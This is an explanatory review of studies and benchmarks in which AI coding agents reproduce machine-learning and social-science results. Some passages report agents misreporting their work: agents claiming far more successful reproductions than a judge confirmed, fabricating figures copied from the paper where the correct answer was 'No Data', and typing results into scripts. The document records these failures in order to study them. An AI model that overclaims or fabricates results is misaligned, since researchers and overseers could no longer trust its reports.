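Of the 73 successful runs, 58 (79 percent) used the authors' main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs that received a label (54 percent). This difference partly reflects the tiers, because 60 of the successes came from papers with released code. The gap was smaller for small trial runs, which appeared in 62 percent of successes and 49 percent of failures.

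A paper's released script is only safe to run if it does what the paper describes. Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced a result that depends on setting γ to 0.9. The released script accepted this value but never passed it on, so the model would have trained with γ at 0.5 and no error message. The agent found the bug by reading the code, fixed it, and got an average precision of 98.90 percent over five runs, compared with the published 98.89.

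A matching number is weak evidence that a reproduction ran the right experiment, as a run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LayerNorm Scaling shows. This method changes how language models keep their internal signals at a steady size. The paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The released script converted the method's name to lowercase, "lns", but the model's code checked for "LNS", so the script never applied the new method. The agent found the mismatch by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement. It fixed the name and confirmed that the model's output changed before using any GPU time for training.

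With the method working, the agent measured 24.93, well within 5 percent of the target, and the judge confirmed the reproduction. But the agent's result without the method, 25.07, was also within 5 percent, so a grader who saw only the number couldn't have told which version the agent had trained. The improvement from the method was 0.97 in the paper but only 0.14 in the agent's experiment, which trained each version once. The agent therefore reproduced the target number but gave only weak support to the claim that the method helps.

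### Unused compute and unreliable verdicts

Failed runs left much of their compute unused, partly because the grants were generous. The four agents together used 1,888 of 10,208 GPU-hours, or 18 percent. The benchmark estimated that the experiments needed only about 4,600, and the agents used roughly 40 percent of that, so more compute would not have helped them much. They fell furthest short on the 12 most compute-intensive papers, where they used 6.2 percent of the grant, or about 11 percent of the estimated need, and reproduced one result in 48 runs.

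The agents' own verdicts were a poor guide to success. They claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the judge found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the judge found 10, so at least 33 of its claims were wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 and the judge found 27, so it failed to claim at least eight of its successes. Because the agents erred in opposite directions, discounting every claim equally can't correct these errors.

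### Misses with no clear cause

In 76 runs, according to the labels, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. This can happen without a mistake, because training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and results can also vary with the hardware and software versions. Nobody has reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate these effects from errors by the agent or in the paper.

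One of these runs tested a language model on arithmetic word problems. The paper reports about 46 percent accuracy, and the agent, MiniMax-M2.7, got 39 percent. The paper describes a test set of 300 problems, but the authors' file contains 200. If we treat those 200 as a random sample, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the agent's result is about two standard errors below the paper's. That is suspicious but not conclusive, especially since the paper's figure is also uncertain. The agent decided against a second run, which would have taken about two of its remaining 31 GPU-hours.

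In other cases the agent was clearly responsible. The Default MoE run also has this label, but its comparison was incomplete because the agent's own time limit stopped the baseline's training early.

Errors in the papers' code are common enough to explain some of the misses. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 papers from the same conference with their code. It found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and the researchers classed 388 as medium or high severity. Machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7 percent incorrect. In many of the discrepancies, the code did something other than what the paper described, as it did for LayerNorm Scaling. An agent may then miss the published number whether it faithfully runs the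 code or follows the paper.

### Reproducing 2,200 papers in 19 days

A much larger exercise ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held a public challenge to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants chose a paper, set their own coding agent to work on it, and published a logbook of its experiments and results. An LLM judge then gave a verdict on each claim. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required agents to label a reduced experiment "toy" and not to present it as a full reproduction. The first 750 participants could each get $20 of GPU credit, enough for only about ten GPU-hours at the price Salunkhe and colleagues use.

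*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post by Abid, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. In 23 percent, at least one claim was judged falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's verdict is not enough to settle whether a paper's claims hold.

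The 23 percent is not a rate of confirmed errors. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers told the judge not to trust the logbooks' own conclusions, and they rechecked every claimed falsification. Abid reports that some of these falsifications were wrong but others held up, and that several research teams confirmed the problems in their papers and began corrections. The confirmed flaws include a faulty theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. Some counterexamples appeared only after a long time, so short experiments had missed them. An agent could have run the code correctly, stopped too early, and wrongly verified such a claim. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and interpret long-run behavior.

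The scoring encouraged quantity and definite verdicts. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second, broke down the winner's 3,863 points. The winner had submitted 363 logbooks, about 19 a day, with 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified, 3 toy and 8 inconclusive. The total fits a rule of two points for a verified or falsified claim, one for a toy result and none for an inconclusive one (2 × (1,770 + 160) + 3 = 3,863).

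Some wrong experiments are easy to recognize. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena covered a paper on how language models process long texts. The experiment consisted of asking Claude Haiku 4.5 ten math problems, twice each. JIghomena used the same test for a paper on generating text more efficiently by dividing the work between a local device and the cloud. Neither experiment used the paper's method. JIghomena described both results as toy-scale, but more math problems would not have made the test relevant. On the same test, the model scored 30 percent in the first logbook and 70 percent in the second.

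## Rebuilding regression tables from a paper's description of its methods

Papers in economics and political science usually present their main results in regression tables. A regression estimates how an outcome, such as wages, changes with another factor, such as years of schooling, among people who are alike in the other ways the researcher has measured. An agent that rebuilds such a table without the original code has to decide whom to include, how to turn raw survey answers into variables, and which version of each statistic to report. Kohler and colleagues tested whether agents can do this from a written description of the methods.

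The 48 papers Kohler and colleagues used come from the Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to check published work. Those researchers had already rerun each paper's original code and got the published results, so broken code is unlikely to explain an agent's failure. A vague description is a more likely cause, because the researchers had the code and never needed to rebuild anything from the text. Kohler and colleagues did not ask people to attempt the agents' task, so it is unclear how well a human would do.

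The papers contain 222 usable tables with 5,149 regression coefficients. Most of the original code is in Stata or R, which social scientists commonly use for statistics. None of it is in Python, which the agents had to use.

### Four steps from paper to grade

A language model first reads the paper and writes a structured summary of its methods. The summary covers the data sources, the sample filters, the construction of each variable and the regression behind each table, but leaves out the results. The system also copies every table, keeping only the row and column labels. Another model selects the least processed version of the data files, so that the agent has to clean the data itself.

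In the second step, the agent gets the summary, the empty tables and the data, and writes a Python script to fill in each table. It never sees the paper. Where the summary is incomplete, the agent may make reasonable assumptions based on common practice in the field, but should note them in its code.

The third step compares each number with the original and gives it a letter grade. The system converts the letters to points, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averages them for each table and then for each paper. It leaves missing numbers out of the average, so an agent is not penalized for skipping hard cells. This matters because GLM-5, in the OpenCode scaffold, produced only 67 percent of the coefficients it was supposed to, compared with 88 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. When Kohler and colleagues counted missing results as failures, a different agent ranked first at the paper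 level.

In the last step, GPT-5.4 compares the agent's script with the authors' code to find the cause of each mismatch. It then checks whether the paper, the summary and the script agree on that point.

The paper and the original code were on the same computer as the agent, though outside the folder it was allowed to use. A program therefore searched the trace of each run for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model looked for other leaks. The researchers inspected suspicious runs and repeated any with a leak. A separate check looked for results that the agent had typed into its scripts. It flagged 42 of 335 runs to some degree, and these averaged 2.55 points, compared with 3.03 for the rest. Typed-in results therefore don't seem to have inflated the grades, although agents may have used them mainly on difficult papers.

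### Coefficients and standard errors

Suppose a study finds that people who took a training course earn $100 a month more than similar people who did not. The $100 is the coefficient. A different sample would have given a somewhat different coefficient, and the standard error estimates how much it would typically vary from sample to sample. If the standard error is $40, the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about $22 to $178.

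Kohler and colleagues judge whether a reproduced coefficient is close to the original by how many standard errors apart they are. If the original is 100 with a standard error of 40, an agent that gets 150 is 50/40 = 1.25 standard errors away. That counts as close, but it earns only a D because it is 50 percent too high. If the standard error were 5, an agent that got 115 would be 15 percent too high and earn a B, but it would be three standard errors away.

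This standard is lenient for a reproduction. The agent has the same data as the authors, so sampling differences can't change the coefficient, and a faithful analysis should give almost exactly 100.

The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got over 80 percent of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values, and even the weakest got more than half. The strongest agents matched more than 40 percent of coefficients almost exactly. Some of the largest misses were harmless. In many, the authors had reported dollars while the data were in cents, which makes a coefficient 100 times too large but doesn't change the finding. In others, the agent had picked the wrong file from several similar ones.

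The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original in 75 to 91 percent of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68 percent of the time, so the weakest agent beat guessing by only about 7 percentage points and the best by about 23. Both were GPT-5.4, which scored 91 percent in OpenCode and 75 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold, so a lack of statistical knowledge in the model can't explain the lower score. In OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other agent and read many more files.

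Whole tables were harder to reproduce. No agent earned an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60 percent of them.

Results also varied between runs of the same agent. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex reproduce 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80 percent of tables stayed within one letter grade, but many individual coefficients changed substantially. Between two runs, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors in 25 to 32 percent of cases. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular coefficient does or doesn't reproduce. Repeated runs can show where an agent's guesses are unstable, but they can't expose a wrong assumption that it makes every time.

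### Party codes read the wrong way round

One of the papers compares how men and women in the US Congress cooperate. Its data record each member's party as 100 or 200, but the paper does not explain which party each number stands for. Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that 100 meant Democrat and got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode took 200 to mean Democrat, as the authors had, and got a B.

Swapping which party is coded as 1 does little harm if party is only a control variable, because the regression still separates the same two groups. It matters when the researcher wants to know whether an effect differs between the parties. Suppose women get 2 more cosponsors per bill than men among Republicans, and 5 more among Democrats. A regression that codes Democrats as 1 and Republicans as 0 gives a coefficient of 2 for being a woman and a further 3 for being a woman and a Democrat. With the coding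 swapped, the coefficients are 5 for being a woman and −3 for being a woman and a Republican. Both results are arithmetically correct, but the coefficient for being a woman now describes the gap among Democrats instead of Republicans.

Opus's guess was reasonable, because Voteview's *Data*, a public source on members of Congress, uses 100 for the Democratic Party and 200 for the Republican Party. Like the agents in the physics tasks, Opus filled a gap with the familiar option, which didn't match the authors' analysis. The authors' file may use a different coding. If it uses Voteview's, the original code has the parties reversed and Opus was right, but a grade based on the published numbers would be the same in either case.

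If the file covers every member, the agent could have checked which code meant which party by counting the members with each code in any Congress where one party held a clear majority.

Opus made a similar mistake with a survey and got a D. It counted answers A1 and A2 as support for the Democrats, but the authors had used A4 and A5. The codes suggest that the answers run from one party to the other, in which case Opus counted Republicans as Democrats.

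### The wrong F-statistic

For a third paper, Opus used the wrong test statistic. To see why the choice matters, suppose a researcher wants to know whether schooling raises wages. People who stay in school longer might have earned more anyway, so an ordinary regression can be misleading. Instrumental-variable regression uses an instrument, which is something that changes schooling but affects wages in no other way. Living near a college might be one.

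The first stage estimates how much the instrument changes schooling, π. Another regression estimates how much it changes wages, δ. The effect of schooling on wages is then

β = δ / π.

If living near a college adds half a year of schooling and $50 to monthly wages, a year of schooling adds 50 / 0.5 = $100. But if the instrument hardly affects schooling, the researcher divides by a number close to zero, and small errors in π, the instrument's effect on schooling, change the answer enormously. With the same $50, an estimate of 0.05 for π would give $1,000, and 0.01 would give $5,000. Andrews, Stock and Sun explain in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that weak instruments can badly bias the results and make confidence intervals miss the true value far too often.

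Researchers use the first-stage F-statistic to look for this problem. It tests whether π could be zero. With one instrument, it is the estimate of π divided by its standard error, squared:

F = (π̂ / SE)².

By a common rule of thumb, a first-stage F-statistic below 10 is a warning of a weak instrument. But F depends on how the researcher calculates the standard error. The simplest formula assumes that the observations are independent and equally noisy. People from the same town often have a lot in common, so a sample of 1,000 people from 20 towns can contain less information than the formula assumes. Suppose the first-stage coefficient π̂ is 0.5, and its standard error is 0.1 by the simple formula but 0.2 once the researcher allows for similarities within towns. F then falls from 25 to 6.25, below the threshold of 10.

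The Kleibergen–Paap statistic allows for linked observations and unequal noise. When schooling is the only variable that needs an instrument, it equals the F-statistic calculated with the larger standard error. In Kohler and colleagues' example, the original table reports this statistic, but the paper being reproduced doesn't specify which F-statistic it is. Opus used the one from the Python package linearmodels and got a D. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode calculated the Kleibergen–Paap statistic itself and got a B.

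The authors may not have realized they were choosing a version of the F-statistic. They used the popular Stata command `ivreg2`, which reports the Kleibergen–Paap statistic automatically unless the user assumes independent, equally noisy observations. Anyone who reran their analysis in Stata would probably have got the same version without thinking about it. An agent working in Python has to know that there are several versions, which the label "F-statistic" doesn't indicate.

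Economists also mix up the versions. Andrews and colleagues examined papers from the *American Economic Review* and found 52 regressions with several instruments and a reported first-stage F-statistic. The standard errors of the main results never relied on the assumption that observations are independent and equally noisy, but at least six of the F-statistics did. The true number may be higher, because most authors did not describe how they calculated the F-statistic.

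The Kleibergen–Paap version is also imperfect, because with several instruments it can be large even when the instruments are too weak for the standard estimation method. Andrews and colleagues recommend the effective F-statistic instead. An agent that reported the effective F-statistic might have helped economists more, but it would still have failed to reproduce the table.

### Whose error is a mismatch?

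Kohler and colleagues attributed all three errors to the original paper, because its text left out a detail the agent needed. Across all runs, their system traced the largest share of mismatches to the paper, the second largest to the agent, and others to missing data or errors in the summary.

These shares depend on how the system attributes mismatches. If the summary omits a detail, a wrong choice about it doesn't count against the agent. This rule is reasonable for the F-statistic, since nothing in the data could reveal which version the authors reported. It is more lenient for the party codes, which a careful researcher might have worked out. A mismatch attributed to the paper can still involve a conceptual error, such as mistaking Republicans for Democrats.

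The labels are also uncertain. Members of the team checked 53 mismatches from four short papers and confirmed that 49 were meaningful. Of the 49 labels for the source of the error, they judged 33 correct and 6 wrong, and were unsure about 10. They confirmed the label for 11 of the 13 errors attributed to the agent, but for only 19 of the 29 attributed to the paper. When two people independently reviewed the same 27 mismatches, they gave the same verdict on the source label in only 13 cases, mostly because one chose "unsure" more often. Better language models may not solve this problem, since people who have the paper and both sets of code often disagree.

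The choice of judge also matters. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reassign the blame for 334 mismatches that GPT-5.4 had already classified. The table shows the percentage of these that each judge blamed on the agent.

| Agent | Mismatches | GPT-5.4 blames the agent (%) | Claude blames the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 50 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 44 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
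| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 56 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 31 | 38.7 | 45.2 |
| GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent | 39 | 35.9 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode | 48 | 39.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 66 | 50.0 | 68.2 |
| All | 334 | 32.6 | 44.6 |

Claude held every agent except Claude Code responsible for mismatches more often than the other judge did. Claude Code runs the same model as the Claude judge, so this could be bias, but the change for Claude Code is only one mismatch. Both judges found the top two agents at fault least often.

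For one political-science paper, the system gave different labels to very similar errors. The paper studies why people in China approve of punishing corrupt officials, and estimates how much of the effect comes from people's views of an official's morality or competence. It uses a form of mediation analysis, a method for separating such indirect effects, to compare two arms of the experiment. Most of the agents replaced this with something simpler, such as a difference between averages. The system attributed Claude Opus 4.6's error to the agent contradicting the summary, but attributed the error to the paper when GPT-5.4 in OpenCode made nearly the same substitution. Both agents had the same summary, so the two labels are hard to reconcile, unless the first was based on a different error in how Opus calculated its p-values.

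### Why better agents seem to have better papers

Kohler and colleagues found that stronger agents tended to have fewer errors blamed on the papers they were reproducing, although all the agents worked on the same papers. This happens because the system looks for causes only when a result is wrong, so it never records a missing detail that the agent guesses correctly.

If a paper leaves out ten details, each with two plausible readings, an agent that guesses at random will get about five wrong, and the system may attribute all five errors to the paper. An agent that knows the field, or tests its guesses against the data, might get only one wrong. The number of "paper" errors therefore depends on the agent's judgment and luck as well as the quality of the paper. GPT-5.4, for example, may have looked up the party codes in the data or guessed them, and the grade is the same either way.

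The tendency isn't consistent in the smaller set of papers behind the table, where GPT-5.4 traced 42 of the best agent's 50 mismatches to causes other than the agent, compared with 25 of the 39 mismatches made by GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent. These causes include missing data and faulty summaries as well as gaps in the papers.

### Mismatches between papers and code

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, mostly from AI research. The mismatches came from problem reports on GitHub and from papers that tried to reproduce other researchers' work. In 55 percent of cases, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the others, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out, or lacks one that the paper describes. The collection excludes ordinary bugs and differences in settings that a user can easily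 change.

One paper, for example, describes multiplying a signal by one number and adding another. The paper's code first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so unlike the method described, it can't amplify the signal. Someone who followed the description exactly would build a different model from the one tested in the paper.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked 22 language models to list the mismatches between the papers and their code. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the real ones. Steps that were in the code but missing from the paper were the hardest to find. A model can find a step missing from the code by checking the code for each step in the paper, but to find one missing from the paper, it has to judge which of the many details in the code were important enough to mention.

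The mismatches that models reported were usually real. In a closer check of 20 papers, 88 percent of GPT-5's reports were correct, but it found only about half of the known mismatches. The agent that Iversen and colleagues used to audit NeurIPS papers also made few false reports, and its long list of discrepancies may likewise be incomplete. Newer models may find more mismatches.

Kohler and colleagues' system has an easier task than a model that reads the paper and code side by side, because it starts from a wrong number and traces it back to particular lines of code. An attempted reproduction can therefore reveal gaps that such a model would miss, but only those that led the agent to a wrong result.

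### What agents do with the authors' code

If missing details cause many of the errors, agents should do better when they have the original code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data for 54 papers in political science, psychology, sociology and communication. The researchers first ran each paper's code three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They then wrote 221 questions about, for example, the value of a coefficient to three decimal places or the largest effect in a figure. They removed titles and authors' names so that the agents could not easily recognize the papers.

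Claude Code with Opus 4.6 answered 93.4 percent of the questions correctly, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex answered 62.1 percent. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0 percent of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8 percent. Kohler and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the papers and scoring differ too much to credit the whole improvement to the code.

Many of Codex's failures were practical. It gave no answer to 17.8 percent of the questions. In some cases Stata was not installed, and in others a script referred to a folder on the author's computer or used functions that newer versions of a package no longer have. Claude Code got around such problems every time.

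About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong, so practical failures don't account for all of its errors. Alizadeh and colleagues list the causes of failed runs but not of these wrong answers, so it is unclear how many came from misunderstandings. Codex's instructions may have contributed to the wrong answers. With the same prompt as Claude Code, it got only 47.2 percent right, so the researchers told it to write a new script for each paper and to translate Stata code into R. This raised its score, but translation can change a default setting, as the F-statistic shows.

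Ten of the questions had no answer because the data were missing, so the correct response was "No Data". Both agents got all ten right in every run when they had only the code and data. When the researchers added the published paper, overall scores rose slightly, but accuracy on these ten questions fell to 63.3 percent for Claude Code and 90.0 percent for Codex, because the agents tended to supply numbers from the paper. The agents fabricated these answers without any pressure to confirm the results.

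A further test asked the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's. Claude Code's accuracy was then 70 percent and Codex's was 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues present both figures as declines caused by the prompt, which is true for Codex but not for Claude Code, whose accuracy had already fallen to 63.3 percent when it had the paper without this prompt. Over three runs of ten questions, the difference between 63.3 and 70 percent is only two answers.

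### One paper at several levels of detail

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of how much the code matters, because it kept the study being reproduced the same and varied how much the agents knew about it. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 had to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

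With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 68.6 percent of the coefficients, and Codex for 77.8 percent. Both exceeded 91 percent once they also had the details of the statistical model. With only the methods, however, each agent matched about 1 percent or less of the entries exactly. Adding the model's details raised Codex's average to 39.4 percent. Two of its five runs matched at least 95.8 percent of the entries and the other three matched almost none, probably because only some runs recovered the original Stata routine and its rounding. With the original code, both agents reproduced essentially everything.

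Alizadeh and colleagues traced many of the remaining differences to four decisions that appear in neither the paper nor its supplement. These were how to classify education, which country to use as the baseline, whether to count people outside the labor force as self-employed, and how to treat the value 999,996 in the income data, which stands for "no answer". Different choices changed the sample for each outcome by up to about 1,000 people.

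The income code shows how underspecification and conceptual error can overlap. Suppose 99 people earn 30,000 and one person, who did not answer, is coded as 999,996. An agent that treats the code as a real income gets an average of (99 × 30,000 + 999,996) / 100, or about 39,700. That would be a conceptual error even though the paper doesn't mention the code, because a careful researcher would notice the strange value. An agent that recognizes the code still has to decide whether to drop the person or estimate the missing income, and either choice can be reasonable. If its choice differs from the paper's, its numbers will be slightly off even though it misunderstood nothing.

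One entry was counted as a mismatch even when the agents had everything. The published table marks a coefficient with two stars for significance. The agents gave it one, which is correct for its z-score of 2.458 under the table's own key.

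## Checking and replicating social-science claims: AI-led teams against human teams

An agent can reproduce every number in a regression table and still miss that the original researchers constructed one of the variables incorrectly. People who check published studies therefore also read the code for mistakes, try other reasonable analyses, and sometimes test the claim on new data.

### A randomized trial with 103 teams

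Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, compared people with and without AI on the first two of these tasks. They held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. At each event, they randomly grouped people into teams of about three, matching them by statistics software (Stata or R) and by whether they attended in person. They then randomly assigned 33 teams to work without AI (human-only), 35 to use ChatGPT as an assistant (AI-assisted) and 35 to let ChatGPT lead (AI-led).

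The AI-led teams consisted of people using ChatGPT, rather than agents working alone. They gave ChatGPT the paper, the code, the data and a picture of the table to reproduce. If ChatGPT could not run the analysis itself, they ran the code it gave them. The rules forbade them to read the paper, data or code themselves, and the organizers trusted them to comply.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results by rerunning the original code, look for errors in the code and data, and run up to two robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced these results with only small changes, such as corrected file paths. They also chose studies with coding errors they knew about but had not made public, so ChatGPT could not have read about the errors.

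| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results (%) | 94 | 91 | 37 |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks (%) | 88 | 86 | 63 |
| Ran two good robustness checks (%) | 79 | 80 | 46 |

The times cover only teams that succeeded. All the selected results could be reproduced, so the failures of 22 AI-led teams did not reveal problems with those results. In later focus groups, members of AI-led teams described made-up reasoning from ChatGPT, long cycles of debugging, and material too long for ChatGPT to process. Debugging and length limits are practical problems, but made-up reasoning could also involve a misunderstanding of the study. The researchers did not count how many failures each problem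 caused.

A robustness check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was valid. For a study of wages, repeating the regression without the largest employer might qualify, but "add more controls" would be too vague. Every human-only and AI-assisted team proposed at least one good check, but six AI-led teams proposed none. Their checks failed mainly because they were unclear or repeated analyses the original researchers had already run.

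### Finding other researchers' errors

Brodeur and colleagues call an error major if it could, in theory, affect the claim under test, even if it doesn't overturn the finding. One example is an error that changes the outcome or the main explanatory variable.

According to *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the code for a housing discrimination study used at the first event set the variable "of color" to zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". Correcting this error changed the main findings significantly.

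To illustrate such an error with invented numbers, suppose real-estate agents show 10 homes to each of 100 white customers, and 8 homes to each of 80 Black customers and 20 customers recorded as "other". The true gap is 2 homes. If the code counts the "other" customers as white, the average for "white" customers becomes (100 × 10 + 20 × 8) / 120 = 9.67, and the gap shrinks to 1.67. The code runs normally and its output matches the published table, so a checker can't find the mistake by rerunning it and has to consider what the variable should mean.

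Human-only teams found about 56 major errors in total, compared with 26 for AI-assisted teams and 8 for AI-led teams. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85 percent of the errors the organizers already knew about. After adjustment for differences between events and teams, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams. It was only 4 points higher for AI-assisted teams, a difference that could easily be chance. Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that were not real, with no clear difference between the three groups.

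It is not clear why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied too much on ChatGPT, for example by asking it to summarize a script instead of reading the script closely. If so, the assisted teams that used ChatGPT least should have found the most errors, but they found fewer than the heavier users. This doesn't rule out over-reliance, because the difference could be due to chance, and Brodeur and colleagues measured use by counting prompts, which is a poor measure of how much a team trusted the answers.

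AI-assisted teams found as many errors in data preparation as human-only teams, but fewer errors in the regressions themselves, such as inconsistent control variables or standard errors. The difference in regression errors was not quite significant (p = 0.072).

A small number of very productive teams may also explain part of the gap. Human-only teams using Stata found significantly more major errors than all other groups. Human-only teams found an average of 1.7 major errors each, with a standard deviation of 2.6, which suggests that some teams found many and others few or none. Effort may have mattered too, because all participants became co-authors however well they did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that members of human-only teams may have tried harder, while others left some of the responsibility to the AI. Random assignment makes it likely that access to ChatGPT lowered the number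 of major errors found (p = 0.006 after adjustment), but it can't show which of these explanations is right.

### What the 2024 results still tell us

The teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window. AI-led teams did not clearly catch up with human-only teams over the year, although the gap in reproduction rates narrowed slightly at the last event.

The 37 percent rate is now a poor guide to how well AI can rerun code. Alizadeh and colleagues' Claude Code agent answered 93.4 percent of their own questions correctly. They also tested it and Codex on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench. With titles and authors' names removed, Claude Code answered 88.9 percent of the questions correctly and Codex 76.5 percent. In 2024, the best agent using GPT-4o scored 19 percent on the hardest level of the full benchmark. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100 percent when the names were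 visible, so they may have recognized some papers or looked up answers.

Agents in these tests don't have to find errors in the original analysis, so the tests can't show whether the trial's other results hold for newer agents. Iversen and colleagues' audit of NeurIPS papers suggests that newer agents are much better at finding mismatches between a paper and its code, at least in machine learning. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to work with or without these newer agents yet.

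### Judging whether a paper's code supports its findings

Hu and colleagues' benchmark contains 112 social-science papers that experts had already checked. The agent gets a paper, its code and data, and a list of its main findings. It must then give a verdict on the paper, as a score from 1 to 4, without human help.

Twenty papers score 1, which means that their main findings can't be reproduced. Another 36 score 2 because of minor inconsistencies or coding errors that don't change the findings. Eight score 3 because of small reporting problems. In one of these, someone probably rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9, although rounding directly to one decimal place gives 3.8. The remaining 48 papers score 4, which means that they are fully reproducible.

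In the first test, the best of three GPT-4o agents gave the right score for 21.4 percent of the papers, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. This was largely because it returned a valid score for only 46.4 percent of them. Hu and colleagues then added advice about common mistakes and told the agent to record a provisional score at the start, which raised its accuracy to 36.6 percent.

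*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reached 44.6 percent with the same model by using separate agents to install the software, run the code and score the result. The figure rose to 50.9 percent after the team corrected 13 faulty tasks. Neither score is much better than always answering 4, which would be right for 42.9 percent of tasks in the original set and 45.5 percent in the corrected set.

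Agents scored some papers too low and others too high. When they gave a 1 to a paper that deserved a 4, it was most often because they couldn't find a file. For one paper, two agents concluded that data were missing without searching the rest of the package, which contained all the data. Failing to find the data was a practical problem, but treating that failure as proof that the data were missing was a conceptual error. When agents gave a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42 percent of cases.

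PaperRepro gave 17 of the 20 papers that could not be reproduced a score of 1. But it also gave that score to 32 of the other 92, most often because it could not install the software or ran the scripts in the wrong order. Only 17 of its 49 scores of 1, or 35 percent, were correct. Some of those 17 may have been correct by accident, since a system that often fails to run good code will also fail to run some bad code. PaperRepro correctly identified only 14 percent of the papers that should have received a 2, whose errors are usually visible only to someone who reads the code carefully.

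### What must stay the same when the data change

Replication also requires finding suitable new data. Suppose a study finds that people who worry about immigration trust their parliament less, and a researcher wants to test this with a later survey. The respondents and the year can change, but the survey still has to measure trust in parliament, not trust in the government or in other people, and cover a population to which the claim applies. The analysis should include the same controls as the original study.

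The original and new scales may also run in opposite directions. If the original study uses high numbers for distrust, worry about immigration will have a positive coefficient. If the new survey uses them for trust, the same relationship will give a negative coefficient. An agent that overlooks this would report that the claim had failed when the new data support it.

*ReplicatorBench* uses 39 claims that human teams had already tested on new data in SCORE, a US government research program. Before starting, each team recorded its plan and what would count as success. For the agents, success means a statistically significant effect at the 5 percent level in the same direction as the original. The human teams met their criteria for 20 of the 39 claims.

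The benchmark divides the work into three stages, with 3,128 checkpoints. In the first stage, the agent extracts 24 pieces of information from each paper and, for 19 of the studies, searches the web for new data. In the second stage, it writes a plan and runs the analysis. In the third stage, it interprets the output and gives a verdict. The researchers supply suitable data for the second stage regardless of what the agent found, so a bad choice of dataset can't affect later scores.

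| Model | Found at least one needed source (%) | Found all needed sources (%) | Execution score | Interpretation score | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63 | 16 | 95.1 | 91.3 | 77 |
| o3 | 58 | 16 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 11 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58 | 16 | 69.1 | 87.0 | 49 |

Finding data was the weakest part. GPT-5 found every needed source for only 3 of the 19 studies, and on average only about 7 percent of the web addresses it returned for a study were correct. The grading is lenient in accepting the home page of the right site in place of the exact dataset, but strict in counting only sources that the human team used, so another suitable dataset would be marked wrong. The scores therefore measure how often agents agreed with human researchers about where to look, but not how many of their other choices were unsuitable.

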